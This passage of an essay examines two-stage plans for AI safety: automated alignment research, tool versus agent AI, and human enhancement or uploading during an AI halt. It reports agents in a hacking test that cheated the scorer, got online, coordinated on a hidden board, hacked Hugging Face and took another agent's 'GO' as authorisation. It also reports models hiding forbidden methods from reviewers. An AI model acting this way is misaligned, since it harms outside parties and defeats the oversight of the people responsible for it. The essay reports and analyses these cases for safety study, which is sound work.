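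The results are also hard to check. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps human researchers align the next. Their main concern is that the research could look convincing but contain a serious error that neither the people nor the agents notice. This concerns them more than an agent secretly sabotaging the research, or nobody finding a solution, in which case people would at least know they had failed. For example, nobody can safely test how a model would behave given a real chance to take over the world, so researchers have to argue from weaker evidence. An obedient AI could get that argument wrong, and people would then confidently launch a dangerous successor.

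### Services and scientists

Some researchers have tried to avoid this danger by designing AI that does useful work without pursuing goals of its own. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described advanced AI as a large collection of services, a model he called comprehensive AI services. One service might translate documents and another might design circuits, while others would develop new services on request. The collection could eventually do everything people expect of an AGI, so Drexler thought building a general agent would offer "no compelling value". AI could still improve AI very quickly, but through a whole research and development system guided by people, rather than through one agent rewriting itself.

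Drexler thought a service could have broad knowledge and still be limited to one task. A translation service, for example, can use extensive knowledge of the world to translate better, and still only translate. This limit is on the service's job, whereas the limits in section 1 are on capability.

Drexler acknowledged that people could use AI services to build dangerous agents, and that his model would reduce but not solve the problem of controlling AGI. In a later statement quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he said the importance of concerns about agents was "assumed, not debated". Companies have since built general models that work as agents for days at a time, so his forecast about what people would want looks doubtful. His account of how AI would speed up AI research has held up better.

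The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a stricter design, a "Scientist AI" with no agency, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Its training objective would not depend on its interactions with the real world, so it would never be rewarded for what people did after reading its answers. Developers could also restrict it to counterfactual questions. Suppose an AI predicts that a vaccine trial will fail, and the trial then fails because investors read the prediction and withdraw their money. An AI that predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer has no such influence on the result.

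One intended use of a Scientist AI is to help people build smarter AI, including superintelligence, more safely than they could with agents. This is the hardest job of the first stage. But a Scientist AI that only answers questions needs someone else to run the experiments. If people run them, the research proceeds at human speed, and if agents run them, the developers have to make those agents safe too.

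### Why tools tend to become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern doubts that people would accept this handicap for long. The first reason is economic. If a person's approval takes up half the time needed for each decision, making the AI infinitely fast only doubles the overall speed. The better the AI gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person. People may also introduce errors. In "advanced chess", where human players used chess programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square.

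The essay's other reason is that agents learn better. A vaccine designer that can choose its next experiment will learn more from each one than a system that only receives the data people collect. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always behave like a tool by giving an answer and doing nothing else. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless.

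*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool asked for the best plan may recommend that its owner use it as an agent, because it is one of the owner's most effective resources. The owner might do so without being persuaded. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* predicts that "a tool smart enough to wield itself will immediately be told to". *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers can't simply choose to build docile tools, because training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven.

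Some critics reply that most of a system's intelligence comes from training a very large model to predict existing data, and that this model does not have to be an agent. They say a developer can add a much smaller part that takes actions. They may be right about where the intelligence comes from, but this doesn't help a two-stage plan much, because if the agent part is small, anyone who has the model can easily turn it into an agent.

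A better reply is that Gwern's economic argument depends on open competition. A company that keeps people in the loop loses customers to one that doesn't, but only if the law allows the second company to operate. Under a halt like the one Aguirre proposes, no company would lose customers for being slower. Gwern expects regulation to delay agents without removing the pressure to build them. That seems reasonable, but the delay only has to last as long as the plan's first stage.

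A two-stage plan also doesn't require AI to lack agency. The genie of section 1 is an agent, so even if Gwern is right, people could still have task-limited AI as long as their agents stayed within the task. In 2026 several companies found that their agents had gone outside their tasks.

### Agents that did not stop

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent has to exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. The goal is tightly bounded, since the agent either has the code or does not. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to communicate and get online, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

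OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days on its premises examining the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents their findings. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 joined the attack.

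Most of the agents had already obtained the codes by cheating, but some had read that ExploitGym also checks how an agent got its code. They carried on hacking, mainly to find out how the scoring worked and how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so days of hacking did not raise their scores. Section 1 described an AI that already has a working vaccine and takes over more laboratories to be surer that it works. These agents did something similar on a task that anyone would have called limited.

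But the agents may not have been calculating probabilities. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the main model involved had rewarded complex cheating, which became more common during the run. It also found that 93 per cent of the exercises the agents discussed on the message board were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising a broken task and for asking about it or stopping. If this works, it would give agents a way to end a job without succeeding, which a bounded goal does not provide by itself.

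The agents also took orders from the wrong source. One agent noted in its reasoning log that its user had not asked it to attack Hugging Face, and it paused. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as authorisation and continued. A task-limited AI has to wait for instructions from the people in charge, so it must be able to tell who they are.

Some agents refused to take part, and OpenAI had not applied all the safeguards that it uses for its public products. When it repeated the exercises with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also thinks its monitoring, which was not turned on for these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. These are the company's own findings, and its agreement with METR and Redwood did not cover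 the effectiveness of safeguards. The safeguards also depend on people responding to them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

Nobody has reported that the agents had open-ended goals of the kind a sovereign would have. Greenblatt found that they seldom seemed motivated to deceive people, although they did try to hide their cheating from the scoring system. It is harder to know what they would have done with more time or more power. METR wants outside investigators to examine that question, as well as whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the planned fixes address the causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

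Anthropic also disclosed, at the end of July, that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This time the company noticed the problem before release, as a careful first stage would require.

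A system that could only design vaccines could not have broken into Hugging Face. But people would want first-stage systems to find security holes, and an enforcement AI would need to disable other people's computers. Developers cannot leave out the dangerous skills these jobs require, so they have to rely on the AI's training, on monitoring and on restricted access.

### How much research AI can do

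The best evidence on whether an AI kept within its task can do safety research comes from Anthropic. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents up to 48 hours to correct a fault in a small model. The ten faults tested included deception, power seeking and *sycophancy* (agreeing with users who are wrong). Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and used the score to choose its next attempt.

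The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each of several tests:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that went from 60 to 80 out of 100, for instance, had closed half the gap to a perfect score. The researchers combined the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the fractions and takes a root. A method that closed half the gap on three tests and none on a fourth would score zero, so an agent could not succeed by fixing only the easy cases. The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test that the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

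Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours each. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. But the people submitted one idea and couldn't revise it, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison. The agents mostly refined known methods, and for sycophancy, 98 per cent of their proposals followed the same basic approach. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour paid to the human researchers.

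The experiment closest to a first-stage plan had one model align a slightly more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The result is impressive for so little time, but the two models were almost equally capable (156 and 158 on the index of AI capabilities the researchers used), and a first-stage AI would eventually have to help align one far more capable than itself.

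All of this is Anthropic's assessment of its own models. The researchers also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of it involved resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in a few cases an agent tried to hide a forbidden method from the reviewer. The researchers warn that a system trying harder to avoid detection could do much worse.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied work that can't be scored automatically. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer each one. The agents did all the engineering, which nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction had not expected. But the researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected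 both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first ideas resembled those of the human researchers, but the agents dropped them after small, weak experiments and used less than half of their budget for running the model. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers kept pointing out serious flaws, and the agents responded by adding caveats. A further run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, but Kirgis and colleagues had no product to promote and published most of their material.

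OpenAI's own account falls between these results. In September it announced that it had built an automated research intern, which it defined as a system for "well-defined research tasks under human direction" (Engadget, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents did about 3.1 days of work for every human workday, but they rarely did high-level planning and people still set the priorities. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help. These figures come from OpenAI, and the number of days an agent works doesn't measure the value of its work.

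### Does a useful first stage shorten the time left?

In all three cases, AI did well where someone had defined the task and could score the result. Some safety research is like this, and Chen and colleagues have automated part of it. The fuzzy judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues are more like the work at which Kirgis's agents failed. Research on making AI more capable may be easier to score, because a developer can measure whether the new model solves more problems. Kirgis and colleagues note that nobody knows how much of frontier development is of this kind.

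How much of the work is well defined matters a great deal. Suppose that learning to build a sovereign and learning to align one would each take ten years of human work, done in parallel. Now suppose that AI speeds up the well-defined parts tenfold, and that these make up 60 per cent of the capability work but only 30 per cent of the safety work. The capability work then takes 4 + 0.6 = 4.6 years and the safety work takes 7 + 0.3 = 7.3. The two would have finished together without AI, but now someone could build a sovereign 2.7 years before anyone knew how to align it. If the percentages were the other way round, the safety work would finish first.

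Chen and colleagues expect something closer to the first case. Some alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so researchers would need many long, expensive runs to study them, whereas feedback on capabilities is easier to get. They therefore think automated alignment might keep improving but fall behind capabilities. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules on the same weekend that OpenAI announced its research intern.

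*LLMs as a planning overhang* concludes that if people are certain to build agents anyway, it might be safer to build them soon, while the available tools are still weak, because better tools would accelerate dangerous agents once those arrived. This reverses the order of a two-stage plan. It makes sense only if nobody can stop people from building agents, which a halt is meant to do. It would also expose people to dangerous agents before they had done most of the safety research.

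The other response is to let AI speed up safety research and keep it off capability research. In the example, the safety work would then take 7.3 years, and the capability work would still take ten or, under a strict halt, would stop. Anthropic's 14-day rule, described in section 3, is a small version of this. The line between the two kinds of research isn't always clear, since a method that makes a model follow its designers' intentions also makes it a better product. A company can still enforce the rule on its own staff, but not on a rival with a similar model or on someone who steals a copy of its own. So whether a useful first stage increases or reduces the time available for safety research depends mostly on how many of the people who have such AI are under the same rule.

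## Could enhanced or uploaded humans be the bridge between the two stages?

Limited AI has so far done worst at research that can't be scored automatically, which includes much of the work of aligning a sovereign. Some writers would therefore use the interim period to make people more capable, through genetics, changes to adult brains or uploading, so that they could solve alignment or at least judge better whether to build a sovereign. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human enhancement, defends the idea in an *FAQ* on whether AGI will arrive too soon for genetics to help. He supports a halt but argues that it needs a longer-term plan, and he compares a halt without one to bailing water out of a boat and never patching the hull.

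### An idea older than the two-stage plan

In a 1993 essay, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge listed enhancing human minds as one of several routes to superhuman intelligence. Wei Dai, who read Vinge as a student, proposed it as a strategy in *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (2011). Dai thought that humans were at best barely intelligent enough to build a dangerous superintelligence, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the same level of intelligence were also enough to build a safe one, which must be harder. Dai suggested using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, and trying to delay AI until they were old enough to work on it.

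Dai also assumed that the risk of building a dangerous AI by accident first rises with ability and then falls, because people of low ability can't build one and people of very high ability avoid the mistake. If that is right, a modest enhancement could be worse than none, since it might only move people closer to the level of ability where the risk is highest.

One commenter doubted that there was any threshold, because people build things with accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence. A species that could only just invent windmills might still reach space shuttles if its science lasted long enough. Dai replied that the argument concerned the next century or so. A civilisation might therefore need geniuses if it has to finish within a few decades, but perhaps not if it could safely wait 1,000 years.

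Yudkowsky had considered the idea in 2008 and tentatively rejected it. He reasoned that working on Friendly AI did no harm if enhancing people was much easier than building AI, but that waiting for enhanced people could be fatal if AI was easier, just as building a Boeing 747 is easier than inflating a bird to the same size. Dai replied that working on Friendly AI took effort away from enhancement, could leak ideas to careless developers or encourage them to compete, and might itself produce a dangerous AI.

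Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director at the time, was also sceptical. He thought that people with IQs of 130 to 170 could probably work out Friendly AI in 50 to 150 years if they studied the right problems and weren't racing anyone. If they failed, he expected it would be because they lacked rationality and philosophical skill, and he wasn't confident that these keep improving with IQ above about 140.

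The proposal then attracted little work for years. In the discussion under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai suspects that Yudkowsky's optimism about building Friendly AI directly was part of the reason. Another participant recalls suggesting that someone should fund enhancement and being told that MIRI was surely doing it already.

Yudkowsky has since changed his mind. He and Nate Soares recommend enhancement in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think alignment is possible, but that today's researchers believing they have a solution is poor evidence that they do. Alchemists were likewise reliably convinced that they were about to make gold. A person one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann might notice when an idea only sounded clever, and stop expecting things to work that don't.

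Yudkowsky and Soares's plan requires governments to stop frontier AI first. The enhanced researchers would need years or decades, and the two don't think such researchers could win a race against AI companies. They call enhancement the most promising of several options but admit it may not work. *SFF's HSEE grant round* describes one source of funding, a themed round of grants for human self-enhancement from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder.

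### What choosing an embryo can do

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from, and companies already test embryos to help them lower their children's risk of disease. The tests use a *polygenic score*. Researchers compare the DNA of very large numbers of people and estimate how strongly each of many genetic variants is associated with a trait. An embryo's score is the sum of the estimates for the variants it carries. The same method can produce a score for intelligence test results.

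The possible gain depends on how much the embryos differ and how well the score detects the differences. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so its variance is 15², or 225. Suppose that genes whose effects simply add together account for half of this, or 112.5. The variance between embryos of the same parents is about half of that 112.5, or 56.25, which makes their standard deviation 7.5 points. On average, the best of two embryos is 0.56 standard deviations above the mean and the best of ten is 1.54 above it. The expected gain is then

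gain = (average advantage of the best embryo, in standard deviations) × 7.5 × (accuracy of the score)

Accuracy here is the correlation between the score and the embryo's actual genetic advantage, so a perfect score would have an accuracy of 1. If a score explained a tenth of the variance in IQ, its accuracy would be √(0.1 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.45.

| Embryos to choose from | Perfect score | Score explaining 10 per cent of differences in IQ | Score explaining 5 per cent |
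|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 5.2 points | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 8.4 points | 5.9 points |

The two right-hand columns are probably still too generous. A score can reflect the home that parents provide as well as the genes they pass on. Embryos of the same parents would grow up in the same home, so the score usually predicts differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers. Many couples also get fewer than ten usable embryos.

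Small average gains could still matter if very large numbers of parents used the method. If IQ scores follow a normal distribution, about one person in 32,000 scores above 160. If a group's average rose by 11.5 points and its spread stayed the same, the proportion would be about one in 1,600. With a rise of 3.6 points, it would be about one in 12,000, so a million children a year would include roughly 85 such people instead of 32. That would be useful, but far short of a whole generation more intelligent than Einstein.

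Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification) is about "strong" enhancement, a gain of around 30 or 50 points. One way to achieve this is to repeat embryo selection in the laboratory. Scientists would choose the best embryos, grow eggs and sperm from their stem cells, combine these into new embryos and choose again, with no children born in between. Dai credits the name "iterated embryo selection" to Carl Shulman, who used it in 2009. Yudkowsky and Soares list Shulman and Bostrom's 2014 paper on the method in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, their appeal for help from biotechnologists. A gain of 30 points would take three rounds if each gave 11.5 points, or nine if each gave 3.6. Both counts ignore that the embryos become more alike with each round, which leaves less variation to select from. Scientists could also edit the DNA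 directly or select whole chromosomes.

All these methods depend on making working human eggs or sperm, or something equivalent, from other cells. Evolution is another reason for caution. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* discusses "Algernon's law", which holds that if evolution could easily have made people more intelligent and didn't, the change probably had some disadvantage. Laboratory selection could get around this by removing harmful mutations more thoroughly than natural selection does, and some old disadvantages, such as a brain's need for extra food, may no longer matter. But nobody can know in advance that a person with an unprecedented combination of variants would be healthy, or as intelligent as the score predicts.

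### The children have to grow up

A child born on the first day of a 20-year halt would be 20 when it ended. An embryo selected today could become a working researcher in perhaps 25 years. In the discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, one participant guessed that stronger enhancement methods might be technically ready in five to ten years if someone spent between $200 million and $1 billion on them. Allowing another year for pregnancy and 25 years for growing up and training, the first researchers enhanced this way would start work in 31 to 36 years. If they then needed ten years to solve alignment, the total would be over 40 years.

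Another participant expected enhancement to take about 50 years, but called this a wild guess. They thought scientists would want to see a lightly modified generation grow up healthy before attempting larger changes. This caution seems right when the subjects are children who can't consent, and it adds about two decades.

The *FAQ* argues that the work is worth starting even if AGI is likely to come sooner. Suppose AGI has a 5 per cent chance each year of arriving and destroying humanity, and enhanced people could permanently remove the danger. If they did so after 40 years instead of 50, humanity's chance of survival would rise by 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5 percentage points. With an annual risk of 10 per cent, the gain would be about 1 point. *New cause area*, an appeal for charitable funding, uses a similar estimate.

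This is a good argument for more funding, but enhancement can only make a halt more useful, not replace one. At an annual risk of 5 per cent, humanity would have only a 13 per cent chance of lasting the 40 years, and at 10 per cent its chance would be 1.5 per cent. If a halt lowered the annual risk to 1 per cent, the chance would be 67 per cent.

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up and let people choose researchers whose character they already knew. The *FAQ* doubts that it would be faster in practice. Scientists can study billions of living people to find out which genes matter, but they have no comparable evidence about which changes to an adult brain would increase intelligence. Each experiment might take months or years, and they couldn't learn much from animals, whose intelligence is hard to compare with ours. Adult brains are also less flexible than children's,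 and the skull and blood-brain barrier make them hard to reach. Benson-Tilsen would probably join an adult programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but without one he expects adult enhancement to take decades.

### Copying a brain into a computer

Uploading, or *whole brain emulation*, would copy an existing person instead of making a new one. It would take four steps:

1. **Scanning.** Technicians preserve a brain and take images detailed enough to show the connections between its neurons. The usual method cuts the brain into extremely thin slices, so the original doesn't survive.
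2. **Reconstruction.** Software follows each neuron's branches from image to image and works out which neurons connect to which, while people correct its mistakes. The resulting map is a *connectome*.
3. **Simulation.** Programmers give every neuron and connection rules of behaviour and run the whole network on a computer. They need to know how strongly each connection acts and how it changes as the brain learns, which a map of the wiring doesn't fully reveal.
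4. **Validation.** Somebody establishes that the result thinks as the person did.

In 1986 biologists published a connectome, or neural wiring diagram, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. For decades, researchers could not reliably reproduce the worm's behaviour from it. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons. In 2025 the MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex and also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons there while the mouse was alive. Such recordings help researchers work out what the wiring does.

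A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's, and the mouse sample was about a millionth of the volume of a human brain. Better microscopes and software might close much of this gap, since people can speed up scanning and tracing by buying more machines. The third and fourth steps depend on scientific understanding, and it is hard to say how long that will take. The *FAQ* predicts that emulation would eventually work but take longer than genetics.

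It isn't obvious when an emulation has been tested enough. An emulation of a physicist might remember her childhood, solve her equations and convince her friends, yet still be slightly less patient than she was or a little more willing to take risks. These traits matter in someone deciding whether to launch a sovereign. The emulation's values would probably be much closer to human values than those of an AI trained from scratch, but people would again be relying on tests to judge a mind whose inner workings they didn't fully understand.

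Despite these problems, uploads are appealing because of their speed. *HIA and X-risk part 2* argues that alignment research is hard to divide among many people, because each researcher has to understand most of the known obstacles before making progress. If so, 1,000 extra geniuses would partly repeat each other's work. A single emulated researcher running at 100 times human speed could do 50 years of sequential thinking in six months. Uploads could also finish the research during a halt far too short for enhanced children to grow up.

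Rivals could run uploads at high speed too, so a halt would have to cover uploads as well as AI. Some writers also imagine uploaded people quarreling and launching a sovereign early.

### Asking a task AI to build the uploads

People could shorten the wait by having a task-limited AI develop uploading, one of Arbital's examples of a pivotal act. The task has an end, and the emulated researchers would provide the judgement the AI lacked.

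The AI would have to be very capable, however. A participant in the *Relitigating* discussion recalled that MIRI thought it would need an aligned task AGI even to run an upload. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training such a system unless governments made an exception. A project outside the treaty would have to solve much of alignment before it could create the people who were supposed to solve it.

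Limits on the AI's knowledge would also be difficult to maintain. The behaviourist genie of section 1 is safer because it can't model human minds well. An AI that emulates brains must understand neurons in detail, and to check the emulation it would also need to predict how a particular person thinks. People could use narrow systems with no knowledge of psychology for the scanning and tracing, and validate the emulations themselves. This looks safer and more compatible with a halt, but it would leave the slowest scientific questions to unenhanced humans.

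Emulation research could also lead to brain-inspired AI before anyone manages to emulate a person, as Bostrom worried in *Superintelligence*. Engineers who learned how the brain picks up a concept from a few examples could use the method in an AI without copying anyone's memories or values. *HIA and X-risk part 2* argues more generally that a partial insight from neuroscience is more likely to help someone build a working mind of some kind than a safe one. A halt that also covered such uses would reduce the danger, but officials would have to distinguish brain research for emulation from brain research for AI.

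### More geniuses on both sides

Steve Byrnes objected to the whole idea in a comment under *Relitigating*, though he called the comment about three-quarters his honest opinion and one-quarter devil's advocacy. He thinks the geniuses the world already has have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI. His simplest assumption is that extra geniuses would speed up every kind of research, so humanity would "wind up in the same place", only sooner.

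Suppose that dangerous AI is 15 years of research away and alignment is 30. If enhancement doubled the pace of both, they would take 7.5 and 15 years, and alignment would still come second. Enhancement would change the order only if it helped alignment more, or if unenhanced people could never solve alignment. The second condition is roughly what Dai's threshold argument implies. Muehlhauser thought ordinary clever people could solve alignment given enough time, so he had less reason to want enhancement.

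Byrnes's conclusion also changes if the halt has a fixed end. If governments could stop dangerous research for only 20 years and alignment took 30, researchers would finish ten years too late. If enhancement doubled their pace, they would finish five years before the halt ended. The enhanced people would have to be working from the start of the halt, though, and no genetic method allows that.

Dai had answered a similar question in 2011, about why cleverer people wouldn't feel the same pressures to build dangerous AI. Dai thought they would see the danger more easily and safe AI would seem less far out of reach, so they would be less tempted to skip safety to save time. If even people of von Neumann's ability couldn't build a safe AI at acceptable risk, Dai expected them to realise this and look for an indirect way, such as enhancing people further.

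Byrnes doesn't think the evidence supports this. In his experience, raw intelligence has little to do with whether someone understands AI risk and acts sensibly on it. He also doesn't expect enhanced people to improve the decisions of presidents and chief executives, because millions of people are already cleverer than many of those in charge. Parents might one day be able to select embryos for character as well, but Byrnes sees no reason they would favour truth-seeking children over ambitious ones.

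A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* raised a related doubt. The commenter estimated that millions of people probably have IQs above 145, and that almost none of them work on AI risk. Ten years ago, one could have replied that they had never heard of it. The commenter concluded that intelligence does surprisingly little for strategic judgement. Interests and circumstances may explain part of this, since a mathematician can understand the danger and still prefer number theory, but enhanced people would have interests and careers too.

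Benson-Tilsen has argued both sides. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) starts with a reversal test. Few people think that making humanity less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI, and it would be odd if today's level happened to be the best one, so a higher level would probably reduce the danger. He also argues that good outcomes need more knowledge than bad ones, just as surgery takes more knowledge than cutting someone with a knife. People building a safe superintelligence may get only one attempt, so they have to understand it beforehand, while people building a dangerous AI can try again after each failure.

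He adds that abundant human talent would weaken the case for building AGI. If large numbers of brilliant people were already curing cancer and ageing, fewer others would want to gamble on a machine that might do it. An AI researcher can now dismiss a warning from someone who knows less about the subject, but that might be harder if most of these plainly more able and better-informed people agreed with it.

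*HIA and X-risk part 2* makes the opposite case as strongly as possible, without endorsing all of it. It separates "Red" research, which scales up proven ideas with money and chips, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas. Enhancement would probably help Blue research most, because Blue research lacks brilliant ideas. Inspectors are also least able to stop Blue research, because it needs only discussion and ordinary computers. Treaties and regulations, by contrast, depend mainly on patient persuasion and politicians' time, which a cohort of geniuses wouldn't increase very much.

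The most serious objection to a two-stage plan is that enhanced people might help end the halt during which they were enhanced. Section 4 described how better algorithms make a limit on computation less effective over time, and enhanced people could speed up that process. The danger would be greatest if enhancement produced many fairly clever people, who could each make AI slightly more efficient, and very few exceptional ones. Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment depends on exceptional people in particular. Ordinary embryo selection would mostly produce fairly clever people.

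The reversal test doesn't settle this, because societies have adapted to roughly the present range of ability. Their schools, laws and police may control people less well if some become far cleverer within one generation. A gradual change would give institutions more time to adapt, but a halt may not last long enough for the change to be gradual.

### Would the bridge still want to go where it was meant to?

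Yudkowsky and Soares say that humans come "pre-aligned", since even the cleverest share the basic motives of everyone else. They recommend increasing intelligence in small steps, choosing people who have already shown themselves kind, and setting up an institution with good incentives. They admit that a group responsible for creating superintelligence could still try to seize power. Their conditions are easier to meet by enhancing adults than embryos, because nobody can tell whether an embryo will be altruistic. An institution that enhanced embryos would have to wait for thousands of children to grow up, then recruit from those who were both suitable and willing. If one in 100 had the right mix of abilities and character, and one in ten of those wanted the job, a team of 50 would require 50,000 enhanced children.

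Their upbringing could also change their values. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that parents who are first to use a controversial technology may be unusually willing to ignore other people's objections, and may pass this trait on to their children. Other people might persecute the children, who could grow up resentful. Exceptional people may also become overconfident because they have always been cleverer than those around them. The essay compares greater ability without greater wisdom to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. Wisdom is harder to select for because nobody has a good test of it. The *FAQ* expresses the hope that if enough people used enhancement, some would have the necessary wisdom by chance.

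Uploads could change much faster. A person whose mind was software could edit it, or make 1,000 copies and keep the ones that worked longest without complaint. The surviving copies might be efficient and loyal to the project, but care less than the original did about everything else.

Both restricted and wide access to enhancement carry risks. Limiting it to carefully chosen people would give a small group an advantage that everyone else had reason to fear. Wide access would give enhanced staff to developers of dangerous AI and to governments that wanted an advantage, though Part 1 argues that it would also strengthen the majority who want to restrain dangerous research. Part 2 assumes that access will be open because restricting it looks impractical and would be hard to justify. Even with open access, the first people enhanced might form a close community whose members made the same mistakes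 and whom society trusted too much.

Emulated people could also be mistreated. If an emulation has experiences, then switching it off permanently may be killing someone. Running it for a year at 100 times normal speed on a problem it never chose could mean a century of forced labour. Early emulations would probably have faults, and a faulty one might suffer without being able to explain what was wrong. The scanned person could consent to the scan, but the copy would wake up in a situation that neither of them fully understood. Before making the first copy, a project would need to settle whether copies could refuse to work, own property or vote, to avoid exploiting the people meant to help humanity reflect.

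### Which routes fit the halts on offer

The proposed halts last from 20 years to as long as necessary.

| Route | When the first researchers could start work | Fit with a 20-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among a few embryos now | In about 25 years | Too late, and the gains are small |
| Repeated selection or gene editing | In 31 to 36 years, or about 50 with a cautious first generation | Far too late |
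| Enhancing adults | Unknown, probably decades without a very large programme | Possible, if someone finds a method that works |
| Uploading through human research | Unknown, probably later than genetics | Very unlikely |
| Uploading with a task AI | Possibly within a few years of building the AI | Fits, but needs an AI that a strict halt would forbid |

The genetic route needs a halt of at least 40 years, including time for the research. Scher and colleagues' agreement could last that long if governments kept renewing it. ControlAI's 20-year halt would end before the first enhanced children had finished university. Enhancing adults would in theory fit a short halt best, but the evidence that it would produce a large gain is weaker than for the other routes.

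Bostrom would probably find most of these dates unacceptable. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of people now alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day, or more than two billion over 35 years. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 if they survive its launch, so launching it immediately lengthens the average life unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97 per cent. When he allows for safety research during a delay, the best delay is usually less than ten years, but longer if the starting risk is very high and safety improves slowly.

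In Bostrom's model, it is best never to launch if the risk is extreme and safety research achieves almost nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares believe we are in that situation now, and they propose enhancing people to get safety research moving. Bostrom also leaves future generations out of the calculation, and counting them would make a long delay easier to justify. Enhanced people might find some of the cures sooner without superintelligence, but enhanced children would still be growing up during the first 25 years, too young to help people who died in that time.

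A government that wanted to keep the genetic option open would have to start almost as soon as the halt began, before anyone knew whether unenhanced researchers could solve alignment. Each year of delay would add a year to the halt it needed.

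## What does the interim period commit humanity to, and would it hold?

A halt long enough to raise a generation of enhanced researchers would outlast the careers of nearly everyone who agreed to it. Their successors would have to keep four things going every year.

| What people must keep up | Who bears most of the cost | What a lapse would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of chips and research | Chip owners, AI companies, scientists in restricted fields | A secret project |
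| Enforcement against states and firms | Taxpayers in the enforcing countries, ordinary people in sanctioned ones | Open defiance that others copy |
| Control of whatever AI secured the world | Its operators, who must accept constant supervision, and everyone its misuse could harm | Theft, or a seizure of power |
| Agreement to wait | Patients, investors and anyone who wanted an early launch | Repeal, or a hasty launch |

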